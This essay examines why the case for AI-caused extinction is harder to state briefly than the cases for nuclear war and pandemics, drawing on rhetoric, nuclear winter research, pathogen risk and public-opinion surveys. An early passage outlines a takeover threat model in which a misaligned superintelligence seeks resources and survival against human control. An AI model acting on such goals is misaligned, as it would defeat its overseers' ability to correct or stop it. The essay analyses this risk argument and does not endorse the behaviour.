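# Why arguments for AI catastrophe are hard to shorten, compared with those for nuclear war and pandemics

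## What it means to shorten an argument

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from artificial intelligence, published the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, signed by hundreds of scientists, executives and public figures: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

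The 22-word sentence states a conclusion without any premise about what AI systems will be able to do, why they might harm anyone, or how extinction would come about. Its force comes from its signatories and from the comparison with two dangers readers already fear. The headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) went further and put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War". But the Center was not trying to argue. It wrote in a preamble that people found such concerns hard to voice, and that it wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts shared them. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) pointed out that this preamble was more than twice as long as the statement. A bare conclusion works well for that purpose, and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) cites a July 2023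 poll in which 70% of US voters agreed with the statement.

The argument behind the sentence usually fills an essay or a book. In outline, companies may succeed in building a superintelligence, an AI system far better than the best humans at almost every task that matters. Such a system could be misaligned, meaning it would pursue goals different from those its makers or users intended. Agents with very different goals would seek many of the same means, such as resources and survival, a claim called instrumental convergence. Seeking them would bring the system into conflict with people, which could end in an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. A listener new to the subject can ask why at any step, whereas hardly anyone asks why a nuclear war would be a disaster.

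Arguments for AI catastrophe may be harder to shorten than those for nuclear war and pandemics because the conclusion depends on more separate premises, because the evidence that would replace those premises is missing, or because people have explained the case badly. Testing these explanations requires being careful about what "long" and "short" mean.

### Three lengths

An argument's minimal form states every load-bearing premise, meaning one without which the conclusion no longer follows, and nothing else. To turn the minimal form into the text a given audience needs, a speaker removes whatever belongs to the shared background (what speaker and listener both already accept) and adds enough explanation and support to make the remaining premises believable. The text people usually write can contain more or less than the audience needs.

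A valid argument may have to be made much longer before it persuades anyone. Aristotle mentions the argument that the Scythians have no flute players because they have no vines, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Brevity of the Enthymeme* works through several ways of putting it. The deduction is valid with just two premises, that there is no wine in Scythia and that flute players live only where there is wine. This would persuade almost nobody, because nobody takes the premise about flute players for granted. So the speaker adds that flute playing flourishes only where there are glittering parties, that such parties require drunken guests, and that drunken guests require plenty of wine. If the speaker also explains where wine comes from, they are telling people what they already know. The text is now several times longer, although the two original premises are still enough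 to establish the conclusion.

Minimal forms of arguments also differ in structure. A conjunctive argument needs all of its premises to be true, while a disjunctive argument offers several routes to the conclusion, any one of which is enough, so it can still hold after most of its text is cut. Page count does not show which kind an argument is, which is part of why people on online forums dispute whether a longer case for AI catastrophe is less probable because of its length.

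### What the audience supplies

Philosophers use the word enthymeme for an argument with an unspoken premise that the audience fills in. In Aristotle's example, a speaker can prove that the athlete Dorieus won a contest with a crown for a prize just by saying that he won at the Olympic games, since everybody knows the prize there is a crown. Later tradition made the missing premise part of the definition. Aristotle did not, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Rhetoric*. He meant a proof suited to public speech, built on opinions the audience already holds, and he advised keeping the premises few because a crowd cannot follow a long chain of inferences. Pastor and Oostdijk (2026), in *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse*, connect leaving premises unspoken with the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim that speakers should not be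 more informative than the occasion requires.

The audience may complete a shortened argument differently from how the speaker intended. A listener can often complete one enthymeme in several ways, and *An Axiomatic Study of the Evaluation of Enthymeme Decoding* (2024) proposes measures for choosing among the candidates, which would be unnecessary if the right completion were obvious. The Center for AI Safety's sentence was read in different ways. Two days after it appeared, one of its signatories, the security expert Bruce Schneier, wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he did not think AI posed a risk of human extinction. He had read the sentence as placing AI in the same "bucket" as pandemics and nuclear war, dangers worth taking seriously without panic, and had paid too little attention to the word "extinction", so he had endorsed a weaker claim than the one written. The critics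 Lazar, Narayanan and Howard (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, took "global priority" to imply urgency, which the sentence did not state, and objected that most of the signatories themselves probably thought runaway AI was some way off.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI for decades, described the general problem in an October 2007 blog post, *Expecting Short Inferential Distances*. He defines inferential distance as the number of unfamiliar steps between what a listener accepts and the conclusion. He suggests that people expect every explanation to take a single step because they evolved in hunter-gatherer bands of at most 200 people, where everyone shared nearly all background knowledge and a speaker with news never had to explain more than one new concept. When a speaker says something without visible support, listeners conclude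 that the speaker is foolish or mad, and the speaker, who finds the point obvious, thinks the same of them.

Yudkowsky's example is a biologist who defends evolution as "the simplest explanation". This phrase is persuasive to a physicist, who has learned a history of science in which simple theories triumphed from Newton to Einstein, but only mildly interesting to someone without that history. Yudkowsky complains that most explainers go back one step when they need to go back two or more. His evolutionary explanation for this mistake is conjecture, and he offers no data for it, but his practical advice doesn't depend on it. Because inferential distance depends on both the speaker and the audience, no single text on AI risk can be the right length for everyone.

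### An analogy from information theory

Computer scientists have an exact quantity that resembles this one. The conditional description length of *x* given *y* is

$$K(x|y) = \min\{\,|p| : U(p,y)=x\,\}$$

Here *U* is a fixed general-purpose computer, *p* is a program, and |*p*| is the program's length in bits. K(x|y) is the length of the shortest program that produces *x* when the computer is also given *y*. If *y* contains a copy of *x*, the program can be very short because it only has to locate and print that copy, but if *y* is unrelated to *x*, the program must produce *x* almost from scratch. Let *x* be an argument and *y* the background of the person hearing it. In this model, the nuclear argument is short because most of it is already in *y*.

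The comparison with Kolmogorov complexity is useful as a picture, but nobody can calculate with it, because arguments have no agreed encoding. For strings of bits, switching from *U* to another general-purpose machine changes K(x|y) by at most a fixed constant, whatever *x* and *y* are. Arguments have no such guarantee, and there is no accepted test of whether two texts contain the same argument. Pastor and Oostdijk mention an old objection in logic, that anyone can make any argument valid by adding the premise "if these premises are true, so is the conclusion". This method shrinks the AI case to "AI is advancing, and if AI is advancing then a catastrophe is possible", which is valid but would convince no one who wasn't already convinced. Counting premises therefore requires judging which ones support the conclusion and which merely assert that it follows.

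People differ a good deal about what an argument leaves unstated. Pastor and Oostdijk had five annotators look for unstated premises and conclusions in 1,482 tweets about vaccination and immigration, using guidelines based on standard patterns of argument. Agreement on whether a tweet contained an argument with an unstated part was 0.516 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. In a follow-up, *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), they trained language models on these judgements, and the models' accuracy score stopped improving at about 0.67 out of 1 however much data they had. Tweets are a hard test because they come without context, but an essay on AI risk has many more places where readers could disagree about what is missing.

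A program succeeds if it reproduces *x*, but an argument also has to persuade, and a listener can recite it perfectly and still reject it. Compressing an argument therefore has to mean shortening it while keeping its power to justify the conclusion to a given audience.

### Ways to cut, and what each one costs

Dropping premises from an argument loses nothing if the audience already shares them. *Using Enthymemes to Fill the Gap between Logical Argumentation and Revision* (2016) formally models how this can fail. In the model, each speaker has an estimate of what she and her listener both know, and a threshold for treating something as common knowledge. If the estimate is wrong or the threshold is badly chosen, the listener cannot reconstruct the argument accurately.

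Leaving premises unstated can also mislead, because listeners examine unspoken premises less closely than spoken ones. Pastor and Oostdijk describe research by Lombardi Vallauri and colleagues on Italian campaign slogans from 2006. Voters mostly did not challenge contestable claims, such as that the left would open the borders, when a slogan only implied them, but they resisted the same claims at once when pilot versions stated them outright. A short text can therefore persuade people because it leaves its weakest premise unstated. Such a text has not compressed the argument, and anyone who measures only whether readers changed their minds will wrongly conclude that it has.

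Pointing to an observed case replaces many premises. Someone who cites Hiroshima doesn't have to argue that an atomic bomb works or that a government would drop one on a city, or explain what happens to the people there. But the case is evidence only of what happened, so anyone arguing from one bomb to a war with thousands has to put some premises back. And there can be no precedent for human extinction.

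Citing experts shortens an argument by replacing its premises with trust in the experts. Aristotle held that listeners believe a credible speaker more readily on almost any subject, and completely where there are no exact criteria and opinions waver, which describes the AI question fairly well. But he also thought that credibility requires competence, good character and goodwill towards the audience, and an audience might accept that the head of an AI company is competent while doubting their goodwill. The listener also learns the experts' conclusion but not their reasons, and so cannot answer the next objection or decide between experts who disagree. According to the press release, leaders at Meta had not signed the statement. People can also respect the experts without agreeing with them. The letter *Existential Risk? I Don't Get It!*, published a week after the statement, is by someone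 who professed real respect for scientists who had signed it but was still unconvinced.

An analogy takes the fewest words. Aristotle describes it as arguing from one particular case to a similar one because both belong to the same kind. An analogy between AI and nuclear weapons therefore assumes that they belong to the same kind, which is much of what people dispute. The speaker also has little control over which features of nuclear weapons listeners apply to AI. Schneier applied the size of the danger. Someone else might apply the idea of a weapon that sits in its silo until a person fires it, which is close to the opposite of what people who worry about misalignment have in mind.

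### Three explanations and what each predicts

If arguments for AI catastrophe are hard to shorten because they have many premises, short versions should fail in predictable places. If a version leaves out misalignment, listeners will ask why a machine would want to hurt anyone. Without instrumental convergence, they will ask why nobody just switches it off. Restoring the missing premise should remove the objection but make the text longer. Different people should also have different cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change their view of the conclusion.

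If arguments for AI catastrophe are hard to shorten because evidence is missing, a single public event should shorten them for everybody, even if the writing doesn't improve. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, said in the 2023 press release that pandemics "were not on the public's radar before COVID-19". Afterwards, a speaker could argue that pandemics are dangerous just by naming the disease. Hendrycks is an advocate and offered no measurements, but this is the sort of change to look for.

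The physicist Michael Nielsen, who believes the risk is real, came to a similar view. He first blamed the weakness of the arguments on poor work, an explanation he later called snotty. After months of reading and talking to people, he concluded in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023) that the arguments on both sides are weak because the problems are intrinsically hard. He contrasts the AI case with time dilation, the slowing of moving clocks in the theory of relativity. Time dilation is at least as counterintuitive as anything in the AI case, yet physicists did not divide into believers and unbelievers, because the facts forced them to accept it. This is one thoughtful person's view from September 2023, and the evidence has changed since.

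If bad exposition is the cause, a better text should persuade people without any new facts. The usual measure is p(doom), a person's stated probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. (Nielsen dislikes the number because the outcome depends on choices people have yet to make.) A fair test compares two versions of the same argument on similar audiences. Persuading people who have never heard the case is weaker evidence, because a mediocre explanation might have persuaded them too. Given the Italian slogans, the test should also check that readers of the better version can state the premises.

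The explanations can all be partly true, and two of them are linked. An observed case replaces premises, so an argument may have many premises because evidence is missing. How people argue after a striking event would distinguish the two explanations. If sceptics drop one objection and move on to the next premise, the argument is hard to shorten mainly because it has so many premises. If the objections mostly stop, as Hendrycks says they did for pandemics, the main obstacle was a lack of evidence.

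## How the cases for nuclear war and pandemics are made

In minimal form, the case for fearing nuclear war has four premises:

1. Several states have nuclear weapons, and thousands of these are ready for use.
2. A single weapon can destroy a city.
3. The states that have them plan to use them in some circumstances.
4. A launch could happen, by decision or by mistake.

The conclusion of the nuclear argument is that a nuclear war could happen and could kill hundreds of millions of people. Its outline is about as long as that of the AI argument, but a speaker can support every premise of the nuclear argument by pointing to something that exists or has already happened.

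*World nuclear forces* (2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, reports that nine states had about 12,187 nuclear weapons at the start of 2026. Of these, 9,745 were in military stockpiles and potentially usable. About 4,012 were deployed with operational forces, including 2,100 to 2,200 on high alert on ballistic missiles. The total is still falling because the United States and Russia are dismantling retired warheads, but Kristensen and Korda, who wrote the chapter, estimate that the usable stockpile grew by about 130 in a year. They also report that several states are giving nuclear weapons a larger role in their strategies and lowering the threshold for using them, so premise 3 doesn't depend on guesses about secret intentions.

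The evidence for premise 2 is Hiroshima. The astronomer Carl Sagan estimated that the bomb dropped there, which had the force of about 12,000 tons of TNT, killed between 100,000 and 200,000 people. In *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe* (1983), he wrote that a typical thermonuclear weapon of the time was about forty times as powerful.

Two of the best-known scares that support premise 4 happened in 1983. On 26 September, Soviet early-warning satellites signalled that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the command centre near Moscow, had minutes to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. He reported a false alarm because he expected an American first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, he distrusted the new system, and ground radar showed nothing. He was right. The satellites had picked up sunlight reflected from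 high clouds. Then in early November, NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer. According to Overpeck (2012), in *‘Remember! it's Only a Movie!’*, the Soviet military nearly mistook the exercise for a first strike. Historians still argue about how close it came to causing a launch, but premise 4 doesn't depend on the answer, because the premise is only that a launch could happen.

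Listeners don't need to know the mechanisms to see how dangerous nuclear war is. Sagan thought it natural to assume, without considering them, that if one thermonuclear explosion is devastating, ten thousand would be catastrophic. He gave estimates of immediate deaths in a major war ranging from several hundred million to 1.1 billion. The superpowers had about four times as many warheads at the time as the whole world has now, so today's toll might be lower, but it would still be intolerable.

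The pandemic case needs only three premises:

1. New diseases that spread from person to person keep appearing.
2. Some of them have killed a large share of the people they reached.
3. Doctors and governments may fail to stop the next one in time.

The Black Death killed between a third and a half of Europe's people in about five years. The influenza of 1918 killed roughly 50 million people worldwide, though estimates run from 17 million to 100 million. A sceptic could reply that medieval doctors knew nothing about bacteria and that doctors in 1918 did not know a virus caused influenza. COVID-19 answers that objection, because it spread around the world within months in an age of gene sequencing and intensive care. The World Health Organization estimated 14.9 million excess deaths for 2020 and 2021 alone. (It is evidence on the other side too, since vaccines arrived within a year.)

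A survey from before COVID-19 gives some idea of what Americans already took for granted. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, published results in January 2019 in which the public rated 15 global risks. Weapons of mass destruction scored highest for impact, with a mean of 3.04. Infectious disease scored 2.69 and harmful consequences of AI 2.29, the second lowest. Yet respondents thought the three almost equally likely, at 49%, 50% and 45% respectively. They already accepted that something might go wrong with AI, but they didn't expect it to be very bad. The survey is old, and "harmful consequences of AI" could mean almost anything, so I wouldn't put much weight on the exact gap.

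### From mass death to extinction

The comparison so far has been unfair to the AI case, because the AI case has a much stronger conclusion. A war that kills a billion people is not an existential catastrophe. For a fair comparison, the conclusion of the nuclear case must also be extinction.

Sagan knew that the case for extinction was harder to make. Many people accepted that a full nuclear war might end civilisation in the Northern Hemisphere, he wrote, but some policymakers dismissed talk of extinction as alarmist. Popular books on the theme had a bad reputation. He opened his article by accepting that apocalyptic predictions need higher standards of evidence than other claims, and he noted that nobody can test the long-term effects of nuclear war by experiment, "at least not more than once". The article, written for lay readers, runs to more than 25 pages with tables and graphs.

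The main argument that nuclear war could cause human extinction is nuclear winter. Sagan was summarising *Nuclear winter* (1983), a paper in *Science* by Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Sagan, known as TTAPS from their initials. In their account, warheads set cities on fire, and the smoke rises too high for rain to wash it out. The smoke blocks sunlight, the ground cools, and crops fail in countries that took no part in the war. For humans to go extinct, the famine and everything that comes with it must then kill every survivor.

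### Nuclear winter, link by link

In the TTAPS scenarios, cooling depended more on what burned than on the total yield. The baseline war had 10,400 explosions with a total yield of 5,000 megatons, a fifth of it on urban or industrial targets. A much smaller war, with 1,000 explosions and 100 megatons, also produced severe cooling because every warhead fell on a city.

The newest full assessment is the US National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), which Congress commissioned. Its committee criticized many earlier studies for assuming tens of thousands of high-yield warheads, which no longer matches the world's stockpiles. It also said that some studies assumed each side would fire its entire arsenal, when about half is more likely. The committee proposed four scenarios for future work, with 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 detonations, and warned that the real number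 could be considerably higher or lower in each.

**Fires.** The amount of smoke is a simple product, added up over the kinds of area that burn:

$$S=\sum_i A_i\,f_i\,e_i$$

Here $A_i$ is the burned area, $f_i$ is the mass of fuel burned per unit area, and $e_i$ is the fraction of that fuel that rises as smoke. In Sagan's baseline war, 12,000 square kilometres of inner city burn, with 10 grams of fuel per square centimetre and 1.1% of it becoming smoke, which makes about 13 million tonnes of smoke. Another 230,000 square kilometres of suburbs burn, with 1.5 grams per square centimetre and 3.6% becoming smoke, which makes about 124 million tonnes. The total of 137 million tonnes exceeds the rough threshold of 100 million at which he expected a climatic catastrophe.

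Most of the smoke comes from the suburbs. If they held half as much fuel, the total from cities and suburbs would drop to about 75 million tonnes, below the threshold. The result therefore depends heavily on how many grams of wood, plastic and paper lie on a square centimetre of an average suburb. This doesn't refute TTAPS, since forest fires would add more smoke and Sagan called the threshold very rough. More than forty years later, the National Academies committee found that researchers still know little about the fuel in urban and suburban areas, and warned that old city fires may be poor guides because building materials have changed.

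**Soot reaching the stratosphere.** Soot can stay for years in the stratosphere, the layer of air above the weather, whereas soot lower down falls out within days or weeks. The fiercest recent dispute is about how much soot gets that high.

Since 2007 the climate scientist Alan Robock and others have modelled a war in which India and Pakistan each explode fifty bombs of roughly Hiroshima size, and have found serious global cooling. Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, then simulated the fires in *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (2018). They found that the fires produced about 3.7 million tonnes of black carbon, the part of soot that absorbs sunlight, but that the vast majority never rose above the weather. None of their simulations produced a nuclear winter. When they instead started their climate model with 5 million tonnes already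 in the upper troposphere, just below the stratosphere, they got effects similar to those in the earlier studies. The two groups therefore mostly agree on what soot at high altitude would do, but, as *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020) explains, they reach opposite conclusions because they assume different kinds of fire and treat the soot differently.

Robock and his colleagues objected that the Los Alamos team had used too little fuel and too much wind, had left out the heat that water vapour releases when it condenses into cloud, and had stopped the simulation too early. In their *Reply to Comment by Robock et al.* (2019), the Los Alamos researchers answered the first objection with new runs over a range of fuel loads, and defended their wind speed and running time. They conceded that the heat from condensation needed more research. They also agreed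 that their simulation had produced no firestorm, which is a fire so intense that it draws in air from all sides and drives smoke upwards in a column. But they argued that a firestorm was unlikely in Indian and Pakistani cities built mostly of concrete. The historical evidence is mixed, since a firestorm followed the bombing of Hiroshima but not the bombing of Nagasaki.

The critics now look right about condensation. Nathaniel Tarshish and David Romps reported in 2022 that firestorm plumes need the heat released by condensing water to reach the stratosphere, so a simulation without it will tend to find little danger. How much fuel would burn is still in question. *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (2020) combined a model of individual fire plumes with a model of the global climate. With 1 gram of fuel per square centimetre, the soot soon fell out and the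 climate hardly changed, but with 16 grams, in fires like the great urban firestorms of the past, the soot reached the stratosphere and cooled the surface. Both camps could therefore be right, but about cities with different amounts of fuel.

The TTAPS study found that in many simulated wars of several thousand megatons, land temperatures could fall to between −15 and −25°C and daylight to a few per cent of normal. Its model had one dimension, height, and left out winds and oceans. Sagan estimated that air circulation would make the temperature drop in the Northern Hemisphere about 30% smaller. *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) reports that later studies in the 1980s softened the most extreme freezing predictions but kept the general conclusion. Researchers later used modern models and assumed smaller arsenals, and still found that a war between the United States and Russia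 could cool the planet as much as the coldest part of the last Ice Age.

In 1815 the Tambora volcano in Indonesia put enough dust into the stratosphere to cool the world by about 1°C, and hard freezes the next year gave Europe and North America a "year without a summer". The eruption is good evidence that particles in the stratosphere cool the ground, but it can't show that cities burning in a nuclear war would put particles there.

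Sagan reported that a temperature drop of 12 to 15°C would by itself end wheat and maize production in the United States, and that American cities held about a week's food. Many countries far from the fighting depended on imported grain. The National Academies committee accepted that cooling would reduce crop yields, but found major gaps in research on how much. Ecologists have studied gradual warming at length, but they cannot simply reverse those results to predict the effects of sudden cold. No one knows how traders, governments and hungry people would behave.

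Lili Xia, Robock and colleagues estimated in 2022 that famine after a full war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people. That would be by far the worst event in history, but it would leave more than a billion people alive. An argument for extinction also needs premises about disease, social collapse and whether people in places such as Australia or Argentina could feed themselves. (Sagan listed both countries as possible early exceptions to the collapse of farming.) The forty biologists who assessed the TTAPS findings in April 1983 imagined an extinction event as severe as the one that killed the dinosaurs, but wrote only that the possibility of human extinction "cannot be excluded". Forecasters also consider extinction by nuclear war much less likely than a nuclear catastrophe.

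The National Academies committee ran no models of its own and did not say how bad any of its scenarios would be. It concluded that uncertainty accumulates along the causal chain and is greatest for the fires and human behaviour. It excluded radioactive fallout because that was outside its remit. A United Nations panel on the effects of nuclear war is due to report in 2027.

A speaker can't shorten the argument by citing experts either, because the experts disagree along institutional lines. Ross says that scientists at universities and civilian agencies have mostly found severe cooling, while scientists at the weapons laboratories have mostly doubted it. In the 1980s Edward Teller, a physicist at the Livermore weapons laboratory, called Sagan a "propagandizer". Ross suggests that the laboratories benefit from an aggressive nuclear posture, which nuclear winter would undermine by making even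 a successful first strike suicidal. That might explain why each side studies what it does, but it isn't evidence about how high soot rises.

The argument that nuclear war would cause human extinction is also long and disputed. Part of the apparent gap between the nuclear and AI cases comes from comparing a claim about mass death with a claim about extinction. The nuclear argument still has an advantage in its middle steps, because researchers can check smoke models against forest fires and cooling models against volcanic eruptions, even though nobody has seen the whole sequence.

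### Engineered pathogens

The case that a natural pandemic could cause human extinction is weak. Our species has survived natural pandemics for about 300,000 years, and a disease that kills its hosts quickly may have fewer chances to spread. In 1950 Australia released the myxoma virus to control its rabbits. The virus killed more than 99% of the rabbits it infected at first. Milder strains took over within a few years because infected rabbits that lived longer passed on more virus, and Australia still has many rabbits.

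The extinction argument therefore relies on someone making a pathogen that evolution has not produced. People would have to learn to make one that spreads easily and is very lethal, and someone would have to release it, on purpose or by accident. It would then have to overcome vaccines, drugs and quarantine, reach remote islands and isolated communities, and leave too few survivors for humanity to recover.

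Public evidence supports the early steps. The Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons programme, and an anthrax leak from a military plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979 killed at least 66 people. In 2001, Australian researchers trying to make mice infertile reported that they had accidentally made a mousepox virus that killed even vaccinated mice. Neither case came close to the later steps, and the anthrax did not spread from person to person.

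A detailed account of how to make a pathogen that could cause a pandemic might convince a sceptic, but it would also help anyone who wanted to make one, a difficulty that the nuclear winter researchers never had. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could pass through the air between ferrets, the usual laboratory stand-in for people. A US government advisory board asked the journals to leave out the methods. It reversed its advice in March 2012 after seeing revised papers, and both appeared in full that year. The board's members had to weigh how much the work would help other scientists against how much it would help an attacker, and they did not all agree.

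When specialists do withhold details, they shorten the argument by leaving out a premise their listeners don't already know. The specialists know it, or claim to, and listeners have to take it on trust. An outsider can't distinguish a specialist with a proof too dangerous to share from one with a vague worry.

Scientists have published a long argument for the danger of mirror bacteria, which would be built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life. Nobody has made one. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that such bacteria might escape the immune systems of people, animals and plants, and called for a halt to work towards making them. The article was a few pages long, but a technical report of about 300 pages accompanied it. The warning needed this much support even though everyone accepts that germs kill. There had been no outbreak of mirror bacteria to cite, so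 the report's length fits the view that missing evidence makes arguments long.

### Asteroids and the burning of the atmosphere

The shortest case for an extinction-level danger is the one about asteroids. Large rocks cross Earth's orbit, and 66 million years ago one about ten kilometres wide hit what is now Mexico and wiped out about three quarters of all species. That one event shows both how an impact kills and how severe it can be. The argument does skip a step, though few listeners would object. People might survive an impact that killed most species, because they have grain stores and greenhouses and might have warning, none of which the dinosaurs had.

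Other advocates use the asteroid comparison for this reason. The subtitle of *Earth in Flames* (2025), which Robock wrote with Brian Toon of the original TTAPS team, likens nuclear winter to the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs. The comparison has some basis in physics, since a nuclear winter would darken the sky as the impact did. It also helps readers picture the final outcome, but it doesn't establish whether soot from a nuclear war would cause it.

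How easily someone can explain the mechanism of a catastrophe is a poor guide to its probability. Astronomers have found nearly all the near-Earth asteroids wider than a kilometre, and none is known to be on course to hit the Earth in the next century. It is therefore possible to explain briefly both the danger from a large asteroid and why an impact is unlikely in that period.

The danger that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere is at the opposite extreme, because it existed only in theory. In 1942 Edward Teller, who was working on the bomb's design, suggested that the heat of an explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If each fusion released enough energy to cause more, the reaction would spread through the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe, another physicist in the group, soon calculated that this was extremely unlikely. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out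 the argument at length in a 1946 Los Alamos report.

Their question came down to one comparison. For the reaction to sustain itself at a temperature $T$, the heated air has to gain energy from fusion faster than it loses energy by radiation:

$$P_{\text{fusion}}(T) > P_{\text{radiation}}(T)$$

Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse at such temperatures, so the paper assumed a rate likely to overstate the danger. Even at that rate, the calculated energy losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. The paper still recommended further work, because the argument was complicated and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

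The physicists could settle this fear by calculation because they could set an upper limit on the one quantity they didn't know, and even at that limit the feared event would not happen. Nuclear winter involves too many uncertain quantities for this, and some of them depend on human decisions. The AI case depends on how minds that do not yet exist would behave, and nobody has a comparable limit for that.

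Physicists' calculations about bombs were sometimes wrong. In 1954 the designers of the American Castle Bravo test expected about 6 megatons and got 15, because they had assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would take no real part in the reaction. Hundreds of open-air explosions have confirmed the calculation that a nuclear bomb would not ignite the atmosphere, but the physicists who set off the first bomb had to rely on the mathematics.

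### How the nuclear case reached the public

On 20 November 1983, three weeks after scientists announced the nuclear winter findings, the American network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a film about a nuclear attack on the United States and its aftermath for people in the Midwest. According to Overpeck, about 100 million people watched, making it the most-watched television film ever. Its makers described it as a "public service announcement" with no political position. Physics World's *The Day After 35 years later* lists Sagan, Henry Kissinger, Robert McNamara and Elie Wiesel among the guests in the panel discussion that followed.

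Supporters of a freeze on nuclear weapons hoped the film would win people over, and defenders of nuclear deterrence feared it would, so researchers had surveys ready. The psychologist Susan Fiske reviewed dozens of studies of the broadcast in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (1986). She reports that people thought about nuclear war more afterwards and became more pessimistic about food, medical care and their own survival. The extra attention faded after several weeks, and the studies repeatedly found no effect on what policies people wanted.

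One reason the film did little to change opinion is that about 77% of Americans already supported a mutual nuclear freeze. The film also included no guidance on what anyone should do, and Fiske notes that single media events rarely change political attitudes.

The detailed studies mostly bear this out. For *Before and after the day after*, Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986) telephoned random samples of Americans on the evening of the broadcast, before and after it aired. Views on defence and nuclear war hardly changed. The one clear shift was a rise in support for President Reagan, although the film's critics had expected it to damage his arms build-up. For *Fallout From The Day After*, Schofield and Pavelchak (1989) surveyed households two weeks before the film and again after it. People became more inclined to take part in antinuclear activities, especially if they had watched, but they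 also felt less able to make a difference and had less wish to survive a war. (Fiske had found no effect on people's sense of political influence, so the evidence on that point is mixed.) Many of these changes also appeared in people who hadn't watched, which suggests that weeks of publicity caused much of the effect.

The film may have mattered more through its effect on Reagan, who saw it a month before the public did and wrote in his diary that it was "very effective & left me greatly depressed". Craig (2023), in *The Day After*, credits the film and its aftermath with helping to make the world safer for a time. The diary is good evidence of how Reagan felt but weak evidence that the film changed his policy, because Able Archer and the other alarming events of that autumn could also have changed it.

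The film *The Day After* made viewers picture a danger they already believed in, since they knew that nuclear weapons destroy cities. A film about AI catastrophe would also have to convince viewers that the danger is real, so *The Day After* is of limited use for judging how short the case for AI catastrophe could be.

Fiske's review has better evidence of what people already believed about nuclear war. When interviewers asked Americans to describe one, one person's full answer was "Death. Destruction. Chaos. Survival. Hiroshima." Most people imagined complete destruction, in rather abstract terms, and did not expect to survive. Without hearing any argument about soot, they accepted something close to the extreme outcome that Sagan needed 25 pages to defend and that scientists still dispute. So a short argument about nuclear war works even when it claims the most severe outcome, partly because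 listeners already accept a premise that specialists wouldn't grant.

That background took decades to build. In the early 1950s only about 40% of Americans rated their own chances in a nuclear war as poor, and 68% expected the military to protect them completely or at least prevent heavy damage. By 1983 about 70% thought their chances were poor, even though officials were still arguing the opposite. Overpeck quotes Thomas K. Jones, a defence official under Reagan who recommended ditches covered with doors and earth, as saying that everyone would make it "if there are enough shovels to go around".

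*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that the nuclear message was so easy to grasp because everyone had seen pictures of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and many millions of people in 1983 had lived through the firebombing of cities in Europe and Asia. People engage more readily with a danger they can connect to their own experience, and they have no similar experience to connect to AI takeover. The paper uses this to help explain why *The Day After* changed opinion and policy, but the surveys did not find that much effect. The explanation could still be right about why people understood the danger.

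Fiske's data suggest that people didn't need personal memory of bombed cities to imagine nuclear war, and that knowing about Hiroshima was enough. Americans' beliefs about nuclear war differed surprisingly little by age. If personal memory were essential, older and younger Americans should have differed much more, and Americans in general should have found nuclear war hard to imagine, because their mainland cities were never bombed. (The surveys were American, so they can't rule out a larger effect of memory in Germany or Japan.) If so, a single event that everybody knows about might be enough to shorten the AI case, without millions of people suffering harm first, provided that the event resembled the danger closely enough.

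### What an analogy can carry over

Because AI has not caused a disaster like Hiroshima, people who warn of AI catastrophe often compare it to nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's statement named pandemics and nuclear war in the same sentence as AI. The following year, *Today's AI Threat*, in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, objected that the nuclear comparison was misleadingly simple. It argued that a nuclear strike is sudden and total, and that treating AI the same way risks repeating the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race so dangerous. The article proposed nuclear winter as a better comparison, because AI disrupts global systems in uncertain ways that build on each other. Its present-day examples were disinformation, polarisation and synthetic media.

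Nuclear winter may well be the more accurate analogy, but it lacks the brevity that made the Hiroshima analogy attractive. Mentioning Hiroshima takes one word, while nuclear winter is the part of the nuclear case that scientists have argued over for four decades. The proposal also changes the conclusion, because extinction and the slow corruption of public debate are different concerns.

A pathogen is closer than a nuclear missile to what people fear from a misaligned AI system, because a virus copies itself and spreads without orders. But a virus doesn't plan ways around a quarantine, and biologists have long experience of what viruses can and can't do. A listener who takes the comparison seriously might conclude that AI needs sealed laboratories and something like a vaccine. Those measures suit organisms, but showing that they suit software would take a separate argument.

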